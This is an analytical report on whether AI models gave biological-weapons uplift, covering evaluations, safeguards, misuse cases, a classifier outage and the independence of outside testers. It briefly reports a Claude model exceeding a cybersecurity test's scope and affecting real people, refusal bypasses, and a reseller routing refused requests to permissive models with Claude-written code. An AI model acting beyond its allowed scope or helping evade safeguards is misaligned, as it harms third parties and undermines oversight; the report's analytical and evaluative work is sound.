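Amodei predicted a "substantial risk" that models would acquire all the missing knowledge, so if they didn't, that would be only weak evidence against his forecast. Suppose he meant a 30% chance and a skeptic would have said 5%. The skeptic would then have given a 95% chance that models wouldn't acquire the knowledge, which is only about 1.4 times Amodei's 70%. If models did acquire it, the evidence for Amodei's view would be stronger, because he gave that outcome six times the probability the skeptic did.

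The condition about guardrails is a bigger obstacle to testing the forecast. Anthropic had added safeguards to the public version of Claude by the time it published the forecast, so for Claude the condition was never met. If nobody has used Claude to build a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, the model may never have been capable of helping, or nobody may have tried.

Researchers can partly get around this in two ways. They can test models with the safeguards removed, which shows what the models would do in the world Amodei described. They can also study cases where safeguards are missing or have failed, such as the stolen and open models that worried Amodei.

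Copied models have since become another such case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses several Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers without permission, a practice called illicit distillation. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copies. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could pick up dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology, even when the copied answers contained little about those fields. Some capable models therefore have weaker safeguards than Claude, so the forecast is not purely hypothetical.

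### What the models know

The clearest test of the claim about knowledge would be to ask a 2026 model Gryphon's 2023 questions and see which it still gets wrong. The questions are secret, and Anthropic has not published such a result, so outsiders have to rely on other tests.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compared the scores of models and human experts on public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk. Models were mostly below the experts in early 2023, but on most of the tests they later clearly exceeded them and approached perfect scores. Epoch AI also thought the questions on one widely used test were more like a science quiz than real work. A perfect score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can supply knowledge missing from textbooks.

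The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organization SecureBio and its collaborators published in April 2025, comes closer. It measures the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments, the kind of practical knowledge that skeptics in 2023 expected models to lack. Models had not yet come near the test's ceiling when Epoch AI wrote. According to The New York Times, ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year. The experts answered questions in their own specialties, so the models' breadth of knowledge alone doesn't explain their higher scores.

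This result is good support for the 2023 observation by Gryphon's virologist that Claude could troubleshoot like a postdoctoral researcher. But experts answer only about 22% of the test's questions correctly, so a model could outscore nearly all of them and still get most questions wrong. Amodei had predicted that models would fill in all the missing pieces, which would take far more accuracy because the task has many steps.

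Anthropic's statements about its 2026 models go further than the public tests. According to a third-party summary by hugobowne in *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the general public, could give specific, actionable information that would save even experts substantial time, and that it was good at combining knowledge from different fields. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5, its top generally available model at the time, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". In 2023, Anthropic had said that its models probably gave only a small benefit over the internet.

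A news item carried by the brokerage Webull reported that Anthropic stopped short of saying its models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic also argued that the models' poor strategic judgment makes it unlikely that anyone could get much from a single interaction. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that a group stuck on one particular fact doesn't need strategic advice and that a single good answer might be enough for it to continue. Which of them is right depends on how many gaps a typical attacker needs to fill, and nobody has published good evidence on that.

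### Why Anthropic and OpenAI acted before they were sure

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic later explained that the model's test results had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule out the model seriously helping people with a basic scientific education make a weapon. It had not established that Opus 4 could help someone do this.

High scores don't prove uplift, so Anthropic had to act without knowing whether the danger was real. It chose to treat the model as dangerous unless it was shown to be safe. If the model was actually safe, this would annoy some biologists and waste money on safeguards. If the model was dangerous and Anthropic had waited for proof, it might not have had any until an attack happened.

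The main new safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers aimed at a narrow class of harmful information. Anthropic also used slower, more powerful classifiers to look for attempts to bypass the first set, and hired companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs that someone had succeeded. Some users could get access without the blocking after Anthropic checked their organization and its security.

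OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and do tasks on a computer. OpenAI's safety policy uses the label "High" for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it treated the model as High as a precaution and switched on the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic had written in 2023 that access to tools could make models more capable in biology, and ChatGPT agent had many tools.

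Both decisions came within about two months of the opening of the forecast window. They show that two leading developers could no longer rule out the danger by about the time Amodei had predicted, but both companies said they were unsure, so the decisions don't confirm that the danger was real. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 had been well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That is a different standard from helping a novice with a known weapon, but Anthropic's statement suggests that Opus 4 could not fill in everything an expert might be missing.

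By the end of the forecast period, Anthropic had reached a firmer judgment. According to hugobowne, it concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. That is a much stronger statement than "cannot rule out", though it is still a company's judgment about its own product.

The thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) redefines the threshold for novel weapons. thezvi worried that the threshold was now too narrow, because it considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, not other ways the model could help. Anyone scoring the forecast by whether a model has crossed a company's threshold has to check whether the definition has changed.

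### Whether novices can use the knowledge

The uplift trials found that models greatly improved novices' scores on written biology problems but had no clear effect on whether novices could complete a whole laboratory workflow.

Anthropic's own trials support the same conclusion. In its planning exercise, people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards made substantially fewer critical errors than people with only the internet. In 2024, Anthropic also ran an eight-person laboratory trial using basic protocols. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took their performance as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought.

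Active Site's much larger trial, which used harder tasks, gave little support to the hint. Few novices finished, with or without a model. The barrier seems to depend on how hard the work is, and making a weapon would be among the harder tasks.

That trial used models from summer 2025, so it tests the forecast at the beginning of the window. By July 2026, the models were considerably better. Anthropic's written judgment about Mythos Preview implies that a new trial would find more uplift, but the laboratory trial had already shown this kind of evidence to be unreliable.

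### What biologists told The New York Times

In April 2026, The New York Times published accounts from experts who had tested chatbots, some of them for AI companies. David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the federal government on biological threats, was testing a chatbot for a company before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot told him how to make a pathogen harder to treat and then outlined a plan for an attack. He was so shaken that he went for a walk. The company added some safeguards afterward, but he thought them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company.

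Relman was especially disturbed that the chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask. This matters for novices, who often don't know what to ask. In 2023, Gryphon's experts supplied the questions, so the red teaming could not show whether a model would give the next step without being asked.

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who had helped with the White House demonstration, gave the newspaper his conversations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude about methods of spreading biological material, threats to livestock and a new toxin. He considered some others too dangerous to share. Another scientist, who asked not to be named, had used a Google research tool to get 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus. The instructions contained mistakes, but he thought they could still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

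Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all replied that the conversations didn't give enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished text that sounds plausible from what a person would need to act. Google said its biologists had found only public information in Esvelt's Gemini conversations, which came from an older model, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. OpenAI said one of Esvelt's examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm.

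The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the ideas for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, compared the models' safeguards to a flimsy wooden fence. The newspaper's reporters got ChatGPT to discuss a lethal virus with a standard method of bypassing refusals.

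These accounts are good evidence that released models would discuss dangerous subjects in detail and did not reliably refuse. They are weaker evidence of uplift than the 2023 red teaming. Gryphon at least asked a fixed list of questions repeatedly, while the newspaper's examples are conversations that experts picked because they were alarming. The experts could tell good advice from bad, and the article doesn't describe any comparison with a search engine. The companies' replies are also hard to check because the dangerous parts of the transcripts are not public.

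### Five cases among Claude's users

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. All the users were in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they had hidden their locations or used resellers.

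| Case | Work | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for giving a virus new properties, with the research planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| 2 | Weeks of planning and data analysis on how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A complete grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system | Did not block it |
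| 4 | A collection of toxins and a program for optimizing them, with medical aims | Mostly did not intervene |
| 5 | Redesign of toxins by computer for a national research program | Mostly did not intervene |

The amount of help varied considerably. In the second case, Anthropic judged it limited and mostly clerical. In the third, the user had Claude Opus 5 write the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The proposed research would have weakened the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins and proteins vague in progress reports. The researcher may have been trying to hide something, or may have been taking ordinary care with sensitive work.

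Anthropic did not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. It pointed out that intent can be hard to see even from inside a program, since thousands of researchers who worked on Soviet biological weapons believed they were doing basic or defensive science. This also makes the cases hard to interpret, because Anthropic could hardly infer the purpose of the scientists' work from their messages if the scientists themselves might not know it.

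The cases do show that trained scientists in state-supported programs value Claude enough to evade controls on its use. In the first case, the operator of the reseller platform was back within days of being banned. The platform later sent other companies' more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude had written much of the code for this, believing the aim was to fix excessive refusals. One company's safeguards are therefore less effective when a more permissive rival model is available.

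None of the cases involved a novice, and Anthropic did not report that any of them led to a weapon. It had also selected them as notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic used the cases to argue for verifying who its biology users are and keeping records of their conversations, policies it was already moving toward. It did not take the cases as a sign of imminent threats made possible by Claude.

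A case in India is closer to what Amodei had in mind. Police in Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician and accused him of preparing a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the suspect had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google searches with AI-written answers. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, the information was already available online, and Google said it didn't know enough to comment. If the accusation is true, a would-be attacker consulted a chatbot, but he was a doctor rather than a layman, and the case doesn't show that the chatbot helped him more than an ordinary search would have.

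### Eleven months without classifiers

The forecast was for models without guardrails, but Anthropic's case for releasing its models depended on the guardrails working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of them had been missing for about 50,000 people. According to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. The people with access produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic judged that many of the vendors' checks would not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

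The cause was a setting intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning. After discovering the problem, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red teaming, and 62 came from neither. Webull reported that Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere.

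This incident is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on the forecast, but it doesn't prove much. The models probably still had their training to refuse. The people were contractors doing a job, and dangerous people may be very rare. If one person in 100,000 wanted to make a biological weapon, a group of 50,000 would have a 61% chance of including no such person. The incident is better evidence about how companies run their safeguards. thezvi thought that anyone claiming to have got around the classifiers might well have found a place where they weren't running, rather than a clever way to word a request.

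Fable 5 has the strictest safeguards Anthropic has described for a widely available model. At launch they blocked almost all biology questions. A classifier sends requests in protected areas to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic sets the classifier to catch clearly harmful requests, requests with both good and bad uses, and a margin of requests that are very likely harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed that margin by rewriting the rules the classifier learns from, with advice from outside experts, and retraining it.

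Fable 5 now handles most health questions and ordinary biology lessons. Requests involving virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic plans to give verified scientists fuller access. The arrangement depends on Opus 5 being too weak to help an attacker much, but in the third case above, Opus 5 did in an hour what would take a scientist far longer.

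### How the three claims came out

The claim about knowledge has held up well. In 2023, models could answer some expert questions, but unreliably. By the end of the forecast period, they beat specialists on hard tests of practical virology, and Anthropic believed that its best models could give attackers information they couldn't find elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell whether the models have all the missing pieces, because Anthropic never published the list. The available evidence suggests that they have most of the pieces and supply them much more reliably than in 2023, and that Amodei's timing was about right.

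The claim about novices remains unproven. The best laboratory evidence comes from the start of the forecast window and is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. Anthropic's later view that its models had probably crossed the threshold is a reason both to take the claim seriously and to repeat the laboratory trial with newer models.

No good public evidence shows that more people can now carry out a large biological attack. The absence of such an attack doesn't refute Amodei's claim, because large attacks would be very rare even if he was right. In its August report, as thezvi describes it, Anthropic estimated the danger from well-resourced groups developing new weapons. It gave each group a 1% to 10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk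 per group of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. Ten such groups would bring the total to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the range thezvi quotes. He thought several of the inputs were too low, and noted that the chance of success must depend on how much AI helps.

Even at the top of that range, about 0.2% a year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe is 99.4%. If AI tripled the risk, it would still be 98.2%. Smaller attacks are more common, but there have been only a few dozen since 1970, or roughly two in a typical three-year period. If AI had doubled the rate, the chance of two or fewer in three years would still be about one in four. Three years of attack records therefore could not have shown whether Amodei was right about this.

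## External testing: how independent and how open the 2023 work was

Anthropic and Gryphon kept their questions and scores secret, so nobody else can check the 2023 results or rerun the tests on a newer model. How much weight the findings deserve therefore depends partly on who produced them and on what terms.

An outside firm such as Gryphon can be independent in some ways and not in others, depending on who pays, who chooses the tests, who controls access to the model, who may publish the results, and who may take them to the government.

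### The terms of Gryphon's work

Anthropic paid for the work. Casagrande wrote that the company approached his firm, Gryphon, and Semafor reported that Anthropic hired it. Neither company has disclosed the fee or the contract. Anthropic later hired Gryphon again for the workshops on other kinds of misuse, and the hope of repeat business can make a consultancy reluctant to upset a client. But most of Gryphon's known clients were public bodies, so it could probably have survived losing Anthropic.

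It is hard to tell which result Anthropic would have preferred, so the usual worry that a paid tester will go easy on the client is difficult to apply here. Evidence of danger was awkward for a company selling Claude, but it also supported the laws that Amodei wanted from the Senate. Gryphon sold expertise in biosecurity, so it stood to gain if AI developers became more worried about biology. These incentives don't make the findings false, but they are a reason for outsiders not to treat the findings as more credible just because they seem to go against Anthropic's interests.

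Anthropic and the experts chose the threat models together, and Gryphon wrote the rubric. That gave Gryphon much more influence than a contractor who only runs a client's test. But Casagrande also listed developing biosecurity policies among his firm's services to AI developers. A firm that helps write a developer's policies is badly placed to judge later whether they are good enough. This was less of a problem for the original red teaming because it was the first work Anthropic asked Gryphon to do.

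Anthropic controlled access to Claude. The experts used an interface the company had built, and Gryphon could compare Claude with simulated earlier versions only because the developers supplied them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing, Stuart Russell described a bad outcome of this kind of dependence. He had spent three years negotiating a research collaboration with a large social media platform, which then decided against it. An official at the OECD, an international economic organization, told him he was about the tenth person with the same story. Nobody has reported similar trouble between Anthropic and Gryphon.

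It is unclear what Gryphon was free to publish. Casagrande called his Senate statement a summary of "what can be shared publicly", but he didn't say who set that limit. It could have come from a confidentiality clause, a request from Anthropic, or his own judgment about what was safe to share. He discussed the models with Semafor, while Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings. His statement was also more alarming than Anthropic's post and more open about what the research lacked, so Anthropic probably wasn't dictating his words, though it may have had the right to review them.

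Gryphon seems to have had the most freedom in dealing with the government. Bloomberg, as quoted by Chemjobber, reported that Anthropic let Casagrande brief officials on his findings as he saw fit, which led to the White House demonstration. This was valuable because officials could question the person whose team had run the tests. But the freedom apparently depended on Anthropic's permission, which a client can refuse the next time. Amodei testified under oath that all the officials Anthropic had briefed found the results "disquieting", but he did not claim that any of them had checked the results.

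### Hired experts, auditors and government testers

Gryphon was a hired expert, not an auditor or a government tester. The table shows how these roles typically differ, with the middle column based on a financial auditor.

| | Hired expert | Auditor | Government tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company | Usually the company, under rules on conflicts of interest | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the tests? | The company and the expert | The auditor, following a common standard | The government |
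| Who controls access? | The company | The company, but it needs the auditor's approval | The company, unless a law compels it |
| Who may publish? | It depends on the contract | The auditor gives an opinion but keeps most of the evidence private | The government |
| Who may tell the government? | It depends on the contract | The auditor, where the law requires or allows it | The tester already works for it |

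While discussing false information in elections at the hearing, Russell said that the stock market would collapse if companies could make up their quarterly figures, so a regulated system of outside audits developed. An auditor in this sense checks somebody else's claim against an existing standard. No such standard existed for biological knowledge in AI models in early 2023, and part of Gryphon's job was to work out what a dangerous answer would look like, which takes an expert. This also means that nobody has yet checked Anthropic's conclusions against Gryphon's data, as an auditor would.

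Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, published unfavorable findings about a Claude model. In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute's report was uncomfortable for the institute too, because it had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic published its own analysis more than two months later.

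A government tester isn't necessarily independent of industry. Senator Blumenthal, who wanted a new agency to oversee AI, warned at the hearing that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate. He saw private lawsuits as one good check on that influence.

### What Deloitte's purchase changed

Deloitte (2024) announced on April 29, 2024, that it had bought substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join its consulting business. The purchase came about nine months after Anthropic published its findings, so it can't have influenced them, but it did make them harder to follow up. Deloitte's announcement didn't list the assets, and neither company has disclosed who now holds the rubric, answers and scores that a reviewer would need to reexamine the 2023 work.

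The purchase also moved Gryphon's specialists from a small consultancy to a very large firm, which depends less on any one AI developer's fees but is more likely to have other business with that developer. Deloitte planned for the team to help develop AI applications in health as well as to identify and manage risks. It also emphasized what it could now offer federal agencies, so the specialists might advise the government about products made by their other clients.

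Accountants have rules for such conflicts. Deloitte's announcement ends with a notice that these rules may prevent it from selling certain services to "attest clients", mainly companies whose accounts it audits. The rules were written to protect the reliability of financial reports rather than tests of AI models, and such testing still has no settled equivalent. When Anthropic hired another consultancy, Accenture, to evaluate its models in September 2026, it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

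### The case for secrecy

Gryphon's detailed results were an information hazard in several ways. The questions were about critical gaps in knowledge, so an attacker could learn what to look for from the questions alone, and the best answers would fill some of the gaps. Scores for individual questions could be nearly as dangerous, because a novice could use them to find the subjects on which the model was almost always right and know which answers to trust. Anyone hoping to get around Claude's refusals could use a description of how the experts did it.

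Anthropic also could not undo publication, whereas it could always release more later if the material turned out to be harmless. Semafor recalled an earlier attempt to control dangerous information after it had spread. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed for a law against publishing bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually banned sharing them in narrow circumstances, apparently with little effect. This is a good argument for holding back dangerous results before they spread. But secrecy achieves little if the information is already easy to find, and whether it was easy to find was the main point in dispute about Claude.

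Yoshua Bengio said at the hearing that governments should classify part of the research on defending against dangerous AI and share it only with trusted parties, while agreeing on safety rules as widely as possible.

These arguments justify withholding the questions, the answers and the detailed scores, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold the model's version number, the number of questions or the overall percentage of correct answers. Knowing that a model got, say, 35% of a secret test right would probably not help an attacker. Anthropic may have had other reasons for omitting these details. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. Readers can't tell from an omission alone which reason applies.

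### The case against secrecy

Amodei used the findings to argue for laws that would bind other companies as well as his own. The people those laws would affect could not check whether Claude's answers were as good as Anthropic believed, or whether the questions covered the obstacles that actually stop attackers.

Honest mistakes can also go uncorrected when results are kept secret. Casagrande's Senate statement overstated the result of RAND's planning exercise, and readers could discover this only because RAND later published its scores. The same statement includes the red teaming results, which nobody has been able to check in this way.

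Secrecy also kept out critics who might have improved the work. Semafor's reporter noticed that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned the practical obstacles that biosecurity specialists described to her. For example, Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that virologists can't reliably predict the effects of each new strain of COVID-19, despite years of intensive study. Gryphon's team had plenty of biosecurity expertise and may well have considered such obstacles, but outside specialists couldn't see how it had done so or challenge the result.

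In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a related argument about the risk of people losing control of AI. She worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Claims about biology are somewhat easier to check, since a technical question usually has a right answer. But Anthropic concluded in 2023 that serious risks might be two to three years away, and even an auditor with all of Gryphon's scores would have had no agreed way to get from the number of right answers to that conclusion.

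### Between secrecy and publication

Anthropic relied mainly on private briefings to officials and other AI laboratories. It was also trying out a process for companies to warn one another about such risks. Amodei told the Senate that this process was meant less to inform the public than to alert other companies. Briefings get sensitive details to people who can act on them, but the company usually decides what to present, and the public learns only that the briefing happened.

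A developer can also publish its methods without its questions. Anthropic could have described how many questions there were, who graded the answers, how often the graders agreed, and how the model did overall. OpenAI has since done some of this. It published results on questions it had written with Gryphon, along with its standards for judging the answers. With these details, outsiders could assess whether a test was well designed, although they would still have to trust the developer about the content of the questions and the scores.

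A third possibility is for a reviewer who is allowed to see the secret evidence to publish a verdict on it. Anthropic asked for something close to this in its July 2023 post. It wanted new third parties that were impartial and able to protect sensitive information to run national security evaluations. It also wanted more independent groups to do this kind of red teaming. Anthropic evidently didn't regard the arrangement with Gryphon as a permanent solution.

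An impartial reviewer still needs a reliable way to measure risk. When Blumenthal asked about research on countermeasures, Amodei said that being able to measure whether a risk is there was "the critical thing", and that without it any regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". Later in the hearing he predicted that tests would at least once pass a system that turned out to be unsafe, so regulators would also need a way to recall it. A regulator using Gryphon's rubric in 2023 could have measured how much Claude knew but not whether that knowledge made an attack easier, so it might have passed an unsafe system.

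Bengio answered the same question by saying that specialists in AI, national security, and biological and chemical weapons should work together on countermeasures, in organizations that were not for-profit. He said that defending humanity against a rogue AI was a different goal from making money and needed an organization devoted to it alone. He also wanted several democratic countries involved, in case one of them stopped being democratic.

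His remark was about research on defenses, but the same reasoning applies to testing. Gryphon was a business. A nonprofit would not have had owners who profited from winning the next contract, but it would still have needed money and access, and if both came from Anthropic, much of the conflict of interest would have remained. Earlier in the hearing, during a discussion of social media data, Bengio had suggested academic researchers as another source of independent judgment. He said that many of them have no commercial ties and that they need to protect their reputations.

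### METR's reviews in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has since read Anthropic's private evidence on other risks and published its disagreements. Nobody did this for the biology findings. The METR reviews discussed here cover misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, and AI automating research. They show how such a review can work, but they are not evidence about biological weapons.

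In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was based only on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

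Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than a public reader would suppose. They couldn't share the examples, but they could tell readers how the examples had changed their assessment. Nobody has done this for the 2023 findings, so readers don't know whether Gryphon's unpublished scores would make Claude look more or less dangerous than Anthropic's summary does.

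Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, which could have made the exercise worthless. The reviewers disclosed this at the top of the review, where they also said that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Neither Anthropic nor Casagrande gave a comparable account of who could change what in the 2023 work.

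METR had also shown it was willing to disagree. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it (METR, 2026). A record like this makes a reviewer's agreement more informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's secret evidence supports its claim. If the reviewer endorses 90% of sound claims but only 20% of unsound ones, an endorsement raises that chance to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If the reviewer instead endorses 80% of unsound claims, the chance rises only to about 53%.

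Soon after the October review began, Anthropic gave METR much closer access. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that six evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and could publish their conclusions without a veto. In November, METR published a "high-access" assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

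Closer access did not mean that the public saw more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a commercial or competitive concern rather than the kind of information hazard that applied to Gryphon's work. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

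Even a short statement about redactions is useful. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR told readers that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. Casagrande could have added a similar sentence to his Senate statement without revealing anything dangerous.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection would have applied equally to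 Gryphon. METR's published disagreements are some evidence that it can be critical, but they don't give it the power to make Anthropic act.

How to fund outside evaluators is still unsettled. Anthropic now holds that an evaluator shouldn't own equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture. Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, a developer could not punish a harsh evaluator by hiring a different one. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Huo found continuing doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

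Anthropic has also named SecureBio as one of its evaluators. SecureBio works on biosecurity, so its role is closer to Gryphon's old one than METR's is.

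## Why later biological risk assessments use the same method

SecureBio is one of several organizations that now do for AI developers roughly what Gryphon did in 2023. Two documents from 2026 can help check whether the tests on Claude became the template for the whole field. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. In November, Reflection AI published its report on Beam, its first open model. Reflection AI was not one of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023, and it had no reported earlier project with Gryphon. Habit inside Anthropic can't explain any similarity between Reflection AI's tests and Gryphon's.

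### The 2023 tests beside two from 2026

| | Anthropic and Gryphon, 2023 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Reflection AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Novices and scientists seeking help along the whole pathway to a biological weapon | People with basic training making a known weapon; a well-resourced team making a new one | Risk added to that from existing open models, including help for a novice |
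| Outside experts | Gryphon and other biosecurity specialists | Specialists questioned the model; outside firms helped build tests | SecureBio wrote the tests; Nemesys Insights and two specialists helped write the trial's rubric |
| Access without safeguards | Monitoring and enforcement off; refusals apparently still on | A version trained only to be helpful, which still refused occasionally | None described for biology |
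| Expert-written questions | Several dozen, all secret | Long virology tasks and a virology test | Four sets, 503 questions in total |
| Automated tests | Developed but not described | Five kinds, with scores | Seven, with scores |
| Uplift trial | None, but Anthropic called for one | Listed as a method, with no separate result | 20 people, comparing two models |
| Decision threshold | None published | Whether the model can help novices significantly, or replace scarce specialists | No material increase in risk over comparable open models |
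| Publication | A short summary without scores | Model version, methods, scores and rating scales | Methods, scores and trial results |

Anthropic still uses much of the 2023 method. It weakens the model's safeguards, then has specialists question the model about the whole process of developing a weapon. It also runs tests more than once to allow for luck. In one automated test, each model gets eight attempts.

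Reflection AI ran every automated test three times. On a set of ten computer-based design tasks, Beam solved every task at least once but succeeded in 82% of its completed attempts. The same gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding reliably made Anthropic's and Casagrande's accounts of 2023 sound so different.

The two companies mostly added ways to compare Claude with people. In 2023 the public had no human score to compare with Claude's. Anthropic now reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average about 22%. For a harder test on designing biological sequences, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the results of 57 people who had done the same task. Nobody has published the data behind that test, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

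Anthropic also has its experts rate how much the model helped them, from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). It calls this rating an uplift score, but the score is a specialist's estimate rather than a measurement, because nobody in that exercise worked without the model. According to the system card, Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That may be a sensible way to save effort, but it makes the experiment that Anthropic called "very important" in 2023 one of the easiest parts of the method to omit.

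Later assessments omit some parts of the 2023 work. Gryphon's comparison with simulated earlier models is no longer necessary, because Anthropic can test a new Claude against its real predecessors. Unlike the July 2023 post, neither 2026 biology section gives a date for future danger.

The table also shows a weakness in the tests on Beam, which used a version that still refused some requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can try to train its refusals away, so a version without them would be the natural one to test. Refusals probably made little difference on the written questions. Beam refused about 5% of the questions on an advanced biology test, and leaving those out raises its score only from 37.9% to 39.8%. Refusals may have mattered more in the uplift trial. Reflection AI also measured refusals directly, while the 2023 accounts report no such measurement. Given 398 high-risk requests,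 Beam refused about 65% of the time, and it answered harmless requests 97% of the time.

### How a project became a routine

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Under this rule, Anthropic can't choose a model's safeguards until it knows what the model can do, and six months of work on one version of Claude doesn't establish what the next version can do. The policy therefore created an ongoing need for the kind of evidence the red teaming had just produced. Under the current policy, Anthropic commits to regularly evaluating its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing its findings.

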